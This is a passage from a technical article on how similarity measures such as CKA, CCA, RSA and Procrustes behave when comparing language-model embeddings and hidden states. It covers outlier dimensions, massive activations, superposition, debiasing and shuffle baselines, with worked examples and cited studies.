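Researchers should therefore drop the first token of each passage before computing the mean. This loses little information about the token, since vectors with massive activations point in nearly the same direction whatever the token is. If the analysis averages each type's occurrences into one row, the first token should also be dropped before that averaging. Otherwise, a word that starts a passage in one in a hundred of its occurrences would have a hundredth of the extreme value in its average.

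Dropping the first token does not remove massive activations at full stops and newlines, and McClendon and colleagues found that the largest activations aren't always at the first position. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a more general filter on the training data for sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into interpretable parts. The filter removes any token whose centred vector is more than ten times the median length. This removes extreme tokens at any position, but does not correct for a dimension that varies widely at every token.

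The same study also tests dividing each centred vector by its length, so that no token counts for more than another. Unlike most remedies for outliers, this doesn't depend on the basis, but it also removes any meaningful differences in length. A model's own layer normalisation has a similar effect. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) uses CKA to train a low-precision copy of a language model and avoids vectors taken before normalisation, partly because of outliers.

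### Removing dimensions or components

In the worked example, deleting the added dimension brings every score back to 1. With real data, researchers have to decide which dimensions to delete and how many. Outlier dimensions differ between models, and even between copies of the same model, so researchers have to use the data to make this choice. They could therefore choose the number that gives the most attractive score.

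All-but-the-top removes directions instead. It subtracts the mean and then removes the largest principal components, usually one per hundred dimensions, or about seven at a width of 768. Timkey and van Schijndel tested it by comparing cosines between words with human similarity ratings. The four sets of ratings covered 1,894 words, and each word's hidden states were averaged over 200 to 500 sentences. All-but-the-top generally improved the agreement, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. In RoBERTa, removing one component worked better than removing seven.

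Removing the largest components may also remove the structure one wants to measure. In the toy table, the first component separates money words from numbers, and removing it leaves only 10 per cent of the variance. *Geometric Stability* (2026) removed the top 30 components from a set of vectors and compared the result with the original, using a version of CKA that corrects for sample size and can fall slightly below zero. The score was −0.076, even though the remaining components were unchanged.

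### What ranks can repair

Using ranks helps when only a few tokens are extreme. With 128 tokens, one extreme token affects 127 of the 8,128 distances. If the layer is otherwise an exact copy, the Pearson correlation with the embedding distances is close to zero, because those 127 distances are far larger than the rest. The rank correlation is still about 0.97, because the 127 distances can only move to the top of the ranking, however large they are.

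Ranking the distances helps much less when the outlier varies at every token. The outlier then changes nearly all the distances and their order, so ranking them cannot recover the original arrangement.

Timkey and van Schijndel used ranks differently, replacing each vector's entries with their ranks before comparing vectors. This improved agreement with human ratings in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardising did. The method depends on the basis, because rotating the vectors changes the entries being ranked.

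### Standardising brings back the basis

Standardising subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so every dimension has variance 1. In the worked example, this raises CKA from 0.27 to 0.999. Timkey and van Schijndel found it the most successful remedy. It improved agreement with human ratings everywhere except in BERT's early layers, and the late layers then agreed with the ratings about as well as the middle layers or better. Earlier studies had found a sharp decline in the late layers and taken it as a sign that those layers specialise in predicting words. At least for word similarity, the decline seems to have come mostly from the measurement.

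However, the result depends on the coordinates. Suppose we rotate the hidden states in the worked example so that the added dimension spreads evenly over all 769 coordinates. Each coordinate then has variance

$$\frac{768\times 1+100}{769}=1.13$$

In one version, standardising divides every coordinate by the same number, which doesn't affect CKA, so the score stays at 0.27. The other version has the same geometry, but its score after standardising is 0.999.

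Standardising works in practice because training puts the outliers on single coordinates. It is therefore reasonable for comparing layers of one ordinary model, but harder to justify for comparing models trained with different optimisers. McClendon and colleagues cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model that was trained with an optimiser chosen to avoid a privileged basis and lacks the usual outliers. Standardising would change this model's scores less than those of a model trained with Adam, so a difference between the two might reflect only the optimiser.

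### Whitening turns CKA into CCA

Whitening gives every direction the same variance, not just every coordinate, so it finds the outlier in any basis. It replaces $X$ and $Y$ with $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$, the orthonormal matrices from the CCA calculation. Since $Q_X^{\mathsf T}Q_X$ is the identity matrix, whose Frobenius norm is the square root of its width, CKA becomes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(Q_X,Q_Y)=\frac{\lVert Q_Y^{\mathsf T}Q_X\rVert_F^2}{\sqrt{d_X}\,\sqrt{d_Y}}=\frac{\sum_i\rho_i^2}{\sqrt{d_X d_Y}}$$

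Here $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the two widths and $\rho_i$ are the canonical correlations. If the widths are equal, the score equals the mean squared canonical correlation. In the worked example the widths are 768 and 769, so the score is 0.999.

Computing CKA after whitening both matrices is equivalent to computing CCA. The score no longer shows whether the layer has stretched the embeddings, and it is meaningless when there are as many dimensions as tokens.

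Whitening also amplifies the directions in which the tokens hardly vary. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) measured this in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The 95 leading directions held 66 per cent of the vectors' size before whitening and 12 per cent afterwards, which is the same as their share of the 768 directions. If the small directions are mostly noise, the whitened score mostly reflects noise.

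### Whether models use their outliers

Removing an outlier dimension from a comparison is easier to defend if the model doesn't need it. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed single dimensions in one late layer at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity hardly changed the predictions. In BERT, the mismatch between a dimension's influence on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was less pronounced.

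Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found much larger effects in BERT than Timkey and van Schijndel did. They disabled dimensions 308 and 381 in all twelve layers by setting 48 of 110 million parameters to zero. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.5 to 58.4 per cent. Disabling two random dimensions left it at 84.5. Their intervention was more severe because it covered every layer, which may explain some of the difference between the two results.

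Massive activations in newer models can matter even more. Owen and colleagues set them to zero at the layer where they first appeared and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity rose from 5.13 to 8,977 for LLaMA-2-7B, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 for Gemma-3-12B. OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations. Replacing the values with their averages from other texts, instead of zero, hardly changed perplexity in nearly all the models.

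So LLaMA-2-7B needs the extreme values, but they can be the same for every text. The model probably uses them in attention. The attention weights in each head must add up to 1, so when no token is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere, and it often goes to the first token. Models can learn to put it there without massive activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model from scratch with a normalisation step after each attention and feed-forward block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520. The first token still attracted nearly as much attention, and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8.

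Massive activations are therefore an artefact in the sense that a model built differently can work without them, though some existing models fail if they are deleted. Whether to include them in a comparison with the embedding table depends on how well they distinguish tokens, not on either of these facts. A value that is nearly the same for "bank" and "seven" in first position cannot help distinguish them, so leaving it out discards little token structure, even if the model relies on it heavily.

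BERT's outlier dimensions are a more difficult case because they carry information about tokens. Puccetti and colleagues found that the magnitude of the hidden states in dimensions 308 and 381 correlates with how often a token occurred in the training data. With these dimensions disabled, BERT predicted common words too often and rare words not often enough. If the embedding table also separates common from rare tokens, deleting the two dimensions could remove structure that the layers had preserved. One way to check is to fit a model that predicts the values in each outlier dimension from the token embeddings, then test it on held-out token types. In the worked example, the prediction would fail completely, so deleting the dimension would be safe.

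## Other known failures: single data points, ignored directions and scores detached from function

An outlier dimension distorts a score through one coordinate, but a few unusual tokens can distort it in any direction, even when no dimension stands out. A score can also stay high after a layer has discarded most of its input, and two models can score as similar when neither can use the other's hidden states.

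### Moving some of the tokens far away

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens to linear CKA when part of the data shifts. Take the centred embeddings $X$, leave a share $\rho$ of the tokens in place, and move all the others a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and the altered table approaches

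$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\mu_S\rVert^2}{\mathrm{mean}_i\,\lVert x_i\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D},\qquad D=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\mu_S$ is the mean embedding of the tokens that stayed, and the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the principal components of $X$. $D$ is the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the embeddings effectively use. It is 768 if the variance spreads evenly over 768 dimensions and 1 if it all lies in one dimension.

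A very long shift outweighs everything else in the altered table, so the table behaves like a single column with one value for the tokens that moved and another for those that stayed. The limit is the CKA between the embeddings and that column, so the direction of the shift makes no difference.

Suppose a layer copies 10,000 token embeddings exactly, except that it moves one of them very far. After centring, this is the same as leaving that token in place and moving the other 9,999 the opposite way, so $\rho$ is 1/10,000. If the token's squared length is average and $D$ is 100, the limit is

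$$\frac{1}{9{,}999}\times 1\times\sqrt{100}\approx 0.001$$

The layer has kept 99.98 per cent of the distances between pairs of tokens, and CKA is almost zero.

A single token must move very far to lower CKA substantially. If the variance spreads evenly over 100 dimensions, moving the token by 30 times the typical vector length lowers CKA to about 0.71, and moving it by 100 times lowers it to about 0.10. Davari and colleagues also moved single images among 10,000 in an image classifier's hidden states, and concede that the distance needed was relatively high. In language models, massive activations are the most likely source of such a shift.

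When more tokens move, the limit depends on which ones. In the toy table, moving the two numbers away from the two money words gives a limit of 0.99. Moving "loan" and "eight" away from "bank" and "seven" gives 0.11, and moving "bank" and "eight" away from the other two gives zero. The 0.99 is misleading too, because the limit depends only on which tokens moved. It would still be 0.99 if the layer had also given "bank" and "loan" the same vector.

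### Changing CKA without changing behaviour

In their simplest experiment, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube as a block. No point moved relative to the others in its cube, and the cubes stayed apart. CKA soon fell below 0.2 with the linear kernel and with RBF kernels of moderate or wide bandwidth. It didn't change with the narrowest bandwidth, 0.2 times the median distance, but as explained earlier, scores at this bandwidth can be high whatever a layer has done.

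They then took the vectors from an image classifier's last hidden layer and moved some of them in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered vectors fell towards zero, although a single linear classifier could still label both sets with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

In their most striking experiment, they retrained the classifier to produce whatever CKA scores they wanted. The training objective kept the network's outputs close to those of the original while pushing the table of CKA scores between all pairs of layers towards a target.

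| Target for linear CKA | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9 |
| High between the first and last layers | 85.4 |
| High between all layers | 85.5 |
| Low between all layers | 85.4 |

They could even make the table of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a goblin while keeping accuracy at 85.3 per cent or higher. In the network with high scores between all layers, they found that part of one image class had moved far from everything else. Training had produced the shift described in the theorem, although the training objective did not specify it.

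A network's accuracy therefore constrains its CKA scores very little. Published scores aren't necessarily arbitrary, though, because ordinary language models aren't trained to reach a particular CKA score. Davari and colleagues say that some of these shifts may not occur in many applications.

They also point out that a shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to it. In most transformers, though, layer normalisation comes before those weights, so the shift still changes what later layers receive, at least for the tokens that moved. If a token has moved by 100 times its usual length, normalisation shrinks the rest of its vector to about a hundredth of the usual size.

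### A few data points that dominate many layers

The shift in the theorem is present in only one of the two sets of vectors. If the same extreme points are present in both, they raise the score instead. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* found blocks of similar layers in image classifiers, and *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced those blocks to a small group of images.

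Nguyen and colleagues measured each image's position along the first principal component. Most images lay close to zero, but some were orders of magnitude further out than the median, and they were the same ones throughout the block. These outliers all had blue backgrounds in one copy of a 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another copy trained from a different random start. To check whether the colour was responsible, they filled a whole image with the colour of its top left pixel. In the first network, the solid blue image produced even larger activations than the photograph it came from, whereas a solid white one produced much smaller activations.

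Leaving out the most extreme 10 per cent of images removed the block of layers with nearly identical scores in all three copies of the network tested, and in one copy 1 per cent was enough. Layers in a block may therefore treat most images quite differently and still score as nearly identical. Scores between two copies can instead be misleadingly low, because different images dominate each copy and keep the score low even if the copies treat the rest similarly.

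Nguyen and colleagues argue that the dominant images reflect a real property of the hidden states, because the networks respond to background colour. But they also trained networks without the block by penalising the dominant component, and these networks generalised just as well.

The same check would work on tokens, by removing those furthest out along a layer's first principal component and recomputing the score. As with outlier dimensions, the score for a comparison with the embedding table is more likely to be too low than too high.

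### Deleting the low-variance components

Low-variance directions cause the opposite failure, because CKA barely reacts when they disappear. Consider again the 768-dimensional table with variance 20 in ten directions and variance 1 in the other 758. If a layer keeps the ten and deletes the rest, CKA is still

$$\sqrt{\frac{10\times 20^2}{10\times 20^2+758}}=0.92$$

The layer has lost 79 per cent of the variance. The Procrustes score with overall scale is 0.21, which matches the remaining share.

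Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether this matters in BERT. They deleted the last layer's principal components one by one, smallest first, and trained a linear probe on what remained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They also measured how far apart the same layer was in copies of BERT trained from different random starts. They counted a deletion as detectable once it changed the similarity score by more than this difference between copies.

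| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe's accuracy started at 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. CKA did not change noticeably until only about 23 of the 768 components were left, and by then the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

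PWCCA did best here but failed a second test. Ding and colleagues compared layer 7 of one BERT with every layer of the same model and of a copy trained from another random start. PWCCA placed the two versions of layer 7 further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer in its own model. Ding and colleagues suggest that random starts mainly alter unimportant components, to which CCA gives too much weight. CKA distinguished the copy's layer 7 from its layers 4 and 10, while Procrustes distance distinguished only layers four or five apart.

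These two tests rely on intuitions about what a measure should detect, so Ding and colleagues built a more general test. They collected many versions of a representation and used the one with the highest accuracy on a task as the reference. For every other version, they computed its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy, then took the rank correlation between the two. The table shows the results for language models.

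| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random start | Questions and answers (probe) | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Layer and random start | Sentiment (probe) | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and random start | Sentiment (probe) | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Random seed for fine-tuning | Misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Seeds for both training stages | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
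| Seeds for both training stages | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

The last three rows concern whole models that were fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested on unusual sentences. In the fourth row, the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it.

Procrustes outperformed the other measures less consistently than the earlier description suggests. It came first in only one row, though it was never last and had the highest average. CKA was slightly ahead in the test where the layer varied, which is the closest of these to following one model through its depth. However, none of the tests included the embedding table, and a sentiment probe needs far fewer distinctions than a comparison of 50,000 vocabulary entries.

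### Superposition: many features in few dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "is a car maker". According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. If so, two layers can represent the same features even though the directions overlap differently in each layer.

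Suppose four tokens each have one feature, and that two layers arrange the four features in two dimensions.

| Token | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan (car maker) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| seven (number) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| bank (money) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| red (colour) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Each feature has its own direction in both layers, so anyone who knows the directions can identify every token. But "Nissan" is opposite "seven" in the first layer and opposite "bank" in the second. CKA is 0.5, the lowest possible score for four tokens spread evenly over two dimensions. A linear map from one layer to the other also explains only half the variance, so linear regression fails in the same way.

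Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derived the general case. Let the columns of $A$ be the directions of the $n$ features in an $m$-dimensional layer, so that $G=A^{\mathsf T}A$ holds the dot products between those directions. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then for two layers $a$ and $b$ with the same features, linear CKA and RSA on dot products both approach

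$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(G_b^2)}}$$

The score depends only on how the directions overlap. If the two layers' directions are random and independent, the score for $n$ features in $m$ dimensions is about $m/(m+n+1)$. Two layers with identical features would score about 0.07 with 10,000 features in 768 dimensions.

Those features may still be recoverable if few are active at once. When $k$ of $n$ features are active, the number of dimensions needed grows like $k\ln(n/k)$. For 20 active features out of 10,000, that is about 124, up to a constant factor. In simulations, Liu and colleagues also found that two systems sharing only some features could score higher than two sharing all of them, if the second pair compressed the features into fewer dimensions.

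Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, studied the problem for measures that pair single dimensions. If a dimension in one network represents one feature and its best match in the other mixes three features equally, their correlation is $1/\sqrt3$, or 0.58. They trained sparse autoencoders to separate the features and compared these instead of the original dimensions. In small artificial networks with 64 features, this raised the matching score at 16 and 32 dimensions but lowered it at 8. It also raised the score in both tested layers of a vision transformer, but only in the deeper of two layers in an older kind of image classifier.

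The benefit was less consistent for regression. One network's original dimensions were generally easier to predict from the other network's separated features than from the other network's original dimensions. Separating the features in both networks usually made predictions worse, probably because each autoencoder adds its own errors. Longon and colleagues admit that an autoencoder might construct new features instead of recovering existing ones, which would undermine the explanation.

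It is unclear how much superposition affects a comparison between a model's embedding table and its layers. The figure of 0.07 assumes independent directions, which are unlikely within one model because of the residual stream.

 

### High alignment without shared function

A good fit between two sets of hidden states may still be useless in the models that produced them. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, fitted a linear map from the hidden states of Pythia-160M to those of Pythia-410M, about two thirds of the way through each model. They trained the map on target vectors scaled to length 1. The translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the real ones, and the map explained 88 per cent of the variance.

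They then inserted the translated vectors into the larger model while it answered 396 questions that required several steps of reasoning. An answer counted as correct if the right word or phrase appeared anywhere in it.

| Hidden states in the larger model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its own, left alone | 8.8% |
| Its own, taken out and put back | 8.8% |
| Its own, plus the translated ones at a strength of 0.01 | 9.3% |
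| A blend, with a weight of 0.30 | 4.9% |
| Translated, rescaled to the normal length | 0.8% |
| Translated, not rescaled | 0.3% |
| Random vectors of the normal length | 0.0% |

The small gain in the third row is within the margin of error. The translated vectors were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length hardly helped, so length explains little of the damage. Zhang and Xin conclude that the remaining errors in direction matter. The missing 12 per cent of the variance may include the information that later layers depend on most. The cosine of 0.97 may also overstate the match, since hidden states often point in similar directions anyway.

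The result covers one pair of small models at one depth. The larger model answered fewer than one in ten questions correctly to begin with, so there was little performance to improve or lose. Zhang and Xin didn't compute CKA, but they expect that the same failure could occur with a high CKA score.

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found a similar gap with a small neural network as the map. For three pairs of models, the mapped vector's nearest neighbour among 20 candidates was correct 45 to 50 per cent of the time. For one pair, inserting the mapped vectors moved the second model's output towards the right question in 23 per cent of 30 trials, compared with none for the control. This never happened for the other two pairs, which both targeted Mistral-7B.

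The same study compared Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5. In the middle layers, CKA was about 0.014 for the trained models and 0.81 for versions with random weights, the reverse of the expected order. The overlap between nearest neighbours was higher for the trained models, as expected, at 0.18 to 0.30 compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for the random ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the CKA result to a few dimensions with very large values in the trained models. However, the comparison used only 24 pairs of concepts, and small samples can inflate the CKA score of the random versions.

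Usama and Chang also found higher CKA between models with random weights (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612). Among trained models, CKA was higher on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), except in mathematics, where it was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. CKA was also higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). These comparisons use different sets of problems, so part of the differences could come from the problems themselves. Still, such scores probably cannot show whether two models reason alike.

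### What counts as a failure

One defense of the measures is that they describe where vectors lie, not how a model uses them. Liu and colleagues interpret their own results this way, arguing that the measures are not flawed because they measure something specific, similarity in the coordinates of the activity. Ding and colleagues add a practical reason to keep geometric measures, which is that any small set of tasks can miss differences between representations. In their data, models with similar accuracy on familiar sentences often differed widely on unfamiliar ones.

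This is a good answer to the Pythia result, which is a problem only if you treat a close fit as evidence of use. It also works for some of the shifts. If a layer moves half the vocabulary far from the other half, about half of all the distances between tokens change, so a lower score is reasonable. The answer works much less well when one token in 10,000 moves. The score of 0.001 correctly reflects where the variance now lies, but it is a very poor summary of a layer that has kept nearly all the distances.

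Whether a score is misleading therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. The table uses two of the earlier claims, that a layer keeps the geometry of the embeddings and that a linear map can recover the embeddings.

| What the layer does to the embeddings | Linear CKA | As evidence about geometry | As evidence about linear recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves one token in 10,000 very far | 0.001 | False "embedding lost" | False "embedding lost" |
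| Moves a random half of the tokens very far | Near 0 | Half right | False "embedding lost" |
| Moves the numbers far from the money words and merges the tokens within each group | 0.99 | False "embedding kept" | False "embedding kept" |
| Deletes 758 low-variance components of 768 | 0.92 | False "embedding kept" | False "embedding kept" |
| Gives the same features different overlaps | 0.5 in the example | Correct | Correct, although the features survive |

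A learned linear map, tested on held-out tokens, would measure recovery better in the first four cases. In the second case, for instance, it could lose at most the one direction in which the tokens moved. In the last case, both the map and CKA would fail, and finding the surviving features would require a nonlinear method such as a sparse autoencoder.

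## Sample size, baselines and controls

Most of the worked examples so far assume many more tokens than dimensions. Real comparisons often use only about a thousand tokens, with vectors of 768 or more dimensions. At that size, two unrelated matrices can have a CKA score of 0.43, so a score means little without a baseline from unrelated data of the same size.

### What unrelated data score

Fill $X$ and $Y$ with independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1. In the numerator of CKA, the products of off-diagonal entries are positive as often as negative, so they cancel on average. The diagonal entries are squared lengths of about $d$ each, which are always positive, so their $n$ products add up to about $nd^2$. The squared entries of each whole table add up to about $nd(n+d+1)$, which gives

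$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd\,(n+d+1)}=\frac{d}{n+d+1}$$

Centring changes this to $d/(n+d)$.

For regression, each centred column is a vector in a space of $n-1$ dimensions, and the columns of $Y$ span a $d$-dimensional subspace. The $R^2$ on the data used for fitting is the fraction of a vector's squared length that remains after projection onto this subspace. For a random vector and a random subspace, this fraction averages $d/(n-1)$, which is the chance level. The mean squared canonical correlation has the same chance level because it averages the same kind of projection.

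| Measure, at width 768 | Chance level | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | $d/(n+d)$ | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.015 |
| Regression $R^2$ on the fitted data | $d/(n-1)$ | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | $d/(n-1)$ | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Overlap of ten nearest neighbours | $10/(n-1)$ | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| RSA, diagonal left out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

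RSA has no such bias because shuffling the tokens pairs every distance in one table equally often with every distance in the other, so the correlation averages exactly zero over all shuffles. Regression on unrelated data tends to give a negative $R^2$ on held-out tokens. With 1,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, least squares fits the noise so closely that the held-out $R^2$ would be about −3.3. Wider models need more tokens. At DeepSeek-V4's width of 7,168, unrelated Gaussian data would have a CKA of 0.13 even with 50,000 tokens.

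Real vectors don't spread evenly over their dimensions, which lowers the chance level for CKA. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its exact average over all shuffles of the tokens:

$$\mathrm{mean\ CKA}=\frac{\sqrt{D_X D_Y}}{n-1}$$

Here $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the participation ratios of the two samples, the measure of effective dimensions from the theorem about shifted tokens. The toy table has a participation ratio of 1.22, so the formula gives 1.22/3, or 0.41. The 24 ways of assigning the four vectors to the four words give only six different dot-product tables, few enough to check by hand that their CKA scores average 0.41.

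The chance level can therefore change from layer to layer even though the width stays the same. If the participation ratio is 400 for both a sample of 1,000 embeddings and an early layer, the chance level is 0.40. If massive activations reduce the ratio to 4 in a middle layer, the chance level there is 0.04. A plot of CKA against depth could have a large dip even if neither layer were related to the embeddings.

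The bias also hides real differences. In the earlier illustration for GPT-2 small, with the variance spread evenly, the true CKA between the embeddings and the hidden states fell by about half, from 1/13 (0.08) after layer 6 to 1/25 (0.04) after layer 12. With 1,000 tokens, the measured score would fall only from about 0.48 to 0.46.

### Debiased CKA

Since the diagonal causes the bias, the remedy is to remove it. Write $\mathring K$ and $\mathring L$ for the two tables with their diagonals set to zero, and $\mathbf 1$ for a column of ones. The unbiased estimator of HSIC, which Song and colleagues derived, is

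$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\mathring K\mathring L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}\mathring K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}\mathring L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}\mathring K\mathring L\mathbf 1\right]$$

The first term adds up the products of matching entries, as before. Deleting the diagonals means that the rows no longer add up to zero, and the other two terms correct for this. Debiased CKA uses this estimator in the numerator and in both parts of the denominator:

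$$\mathrm{CKA}_u=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}_u(L,L)}}$$

After the correction, an exact rotated copy still scores 1, but unrelated data score zero on average, so individual scores can be negative. Shi and colleagues prove that the average over all shuffles is exactly zero and that the mean squared score is $2/(n(n-3))$. Chance scores are typically about 0.0014 in size with 1,000 tokens but about 0.7 with four, so the correction doesn't make a tiny sample reliable. In the toy table, the score for the layer that groups "bank" with "eight" falls from 0.01 to −0.66, which is within the normal range of chance.

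*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) shows how much debiasing CKA can matter. The paper compares a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. An approximation it cites gives an ordinary CKA of about 0.07 for the narrowest matrix and 0.71 for the widest. Debiased CKA stayed near zero at every width.

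Murphy and colleagues then compared two image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at pictures. They used fMRI recordings for 720 pictures and recordings from MEG, which measures magnetic fields outside the head, for 1,854. Ordinary CKA rose through the layers of both classifiers, but it rose in much the same way when they shuffled the brain responses. For MEG, the real and shuffled scores were equal. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and the real MEG data, and slightly positive for the real fMRI data. Only the debiased scores showed the known pattern in which early visual areas match early layers and later areas match later layers. Without the correction, someone could have concluded, without good evidence, that both classifiers resemble the MEG responses.

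Within one language model, the embeddings and hidden states usually have the same width, so the problem of unequal widths that Murphy and colleagues describe doesn't arise. Their effective dimensions still vary, so the correction is still worth making. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) used debiased CKA to compare GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate it. They averaged the 768-dimensional hidden states over each of 1,000 short stories. Debiased CKA was 0.314 at layer 5 of both models, counting from zero. Ordinary CKA is 0.43 for unrelated Gaussian data of this size, though its bias may be smaller for averaged hidden states, which probably use fewer effective dimensions.

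### Calibrating other measures by shuffling

Debiased CKA needs a formula of its own, but shuffling works for any measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* turns the shuffling test used for RSA into a corrected score. Find the threshold $\tau$ that only 5 per cent of the scores from a few hundred shuffles exceed, and rescale the real score $s$:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

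In the GPT-2 illustration, the measured score after layer 6 is 0.48 and $\tau$ is slightly above 0.43, so the calibrated score is about 0.08, which is the true value. In tests on artificial data, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. Calibration is most useful for measures that lack a simple correction, such as PWCCA and Procrustes.

Searching for the best layer adds another bias, because the highest of many chance scores exceeds the average one. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* therefore calibrates scores by repeating the whole search after every shuffle, using the same shuffled order for all layers. It applies this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, where earlier work had found that better models are more alike. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' performance from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour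 overlap stayed at about 0.85.

Shi and colleagues dispute part of that result. The layer with the highest chance level sets the threshold for a maximum over layers, and it may not be the layer with the highest real score. For the first LLaMA models, calibrating the maximum changed the rank correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, but with only three sizes, neither figure is reliable evidence of a trend. In all four model families they tested, however, calibrated CKA at a fixed depth kept the direction of its trend when they first clipped the vectors and scaled them to length 1. Calibrating each layer separately is therefore safer than reporting the best one when plotting similarity to the embedding table.

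The number of tokens also affects neighbour overlap, and shuffling can't correct for this. In a larger sample, a token's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so overlap at the same $k$ depends on finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues enlarged a set of captioned images from 256 to 16,384, and the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. When they increased $k$ in proportion to the sample, the overlap was nearly stable for large enough $k$. Overlap scores from two studies that both use ten neighbours are therefore not directly comparable if their vocabularies differ in size.

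### Repeated tokens

The earlier warning about shuffling repeated tokens one row at a time also applies to CKA. Suppose there are 500 token types with 20 occurrences each, giving 10,000 rows, and a layer assigns each type a random vector that is the same in every context. The layer has then lost all relations between different words. The table shows the results at width 768 when the embeddings are also random.

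| Score or baseline | Value |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CKA | 0.61 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.59 |
| Average ordinary CKA after shuffling individual rows | 0.03 |
| Average ordinary CKA after shuffling whole types | 0.61 |

Debiasing hardly changes the score because it removes only the comparison of each row with itself. The 190,000 comparisons between different occurrences of the same word remain, and they act like extra diagonal entries. Shuffling individual rows makes the score of 0.61 look well above chance, but moving all 20 occurrences of each word together shows that chance alone would produce the same score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* recommends such restricted shuffles for grouped data. With one row per word, debiased CKA works as intended.

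### Frequency and position

A layer can score well just by keeping common tokens apart from rare ones. If one direction in each space encodes log frequency and has variance 100, while the other 768 directions have variance 1 and are unrelated between the spaces, CKA is 0.93. Two layers that shared only an outlier dimension had the same CKA.

Shuffling token types only within narrow frequency bands tests how much of the score comes from frequency, since "bank" may swap with another common word but not with a rare one. An ordinary shuffle can't test this because it destroys the frequency pattern along with all other structure. In this example, the baseline from the within-band shuffle stays close to 0.93, which shows that frequency explains nearly the whole score.

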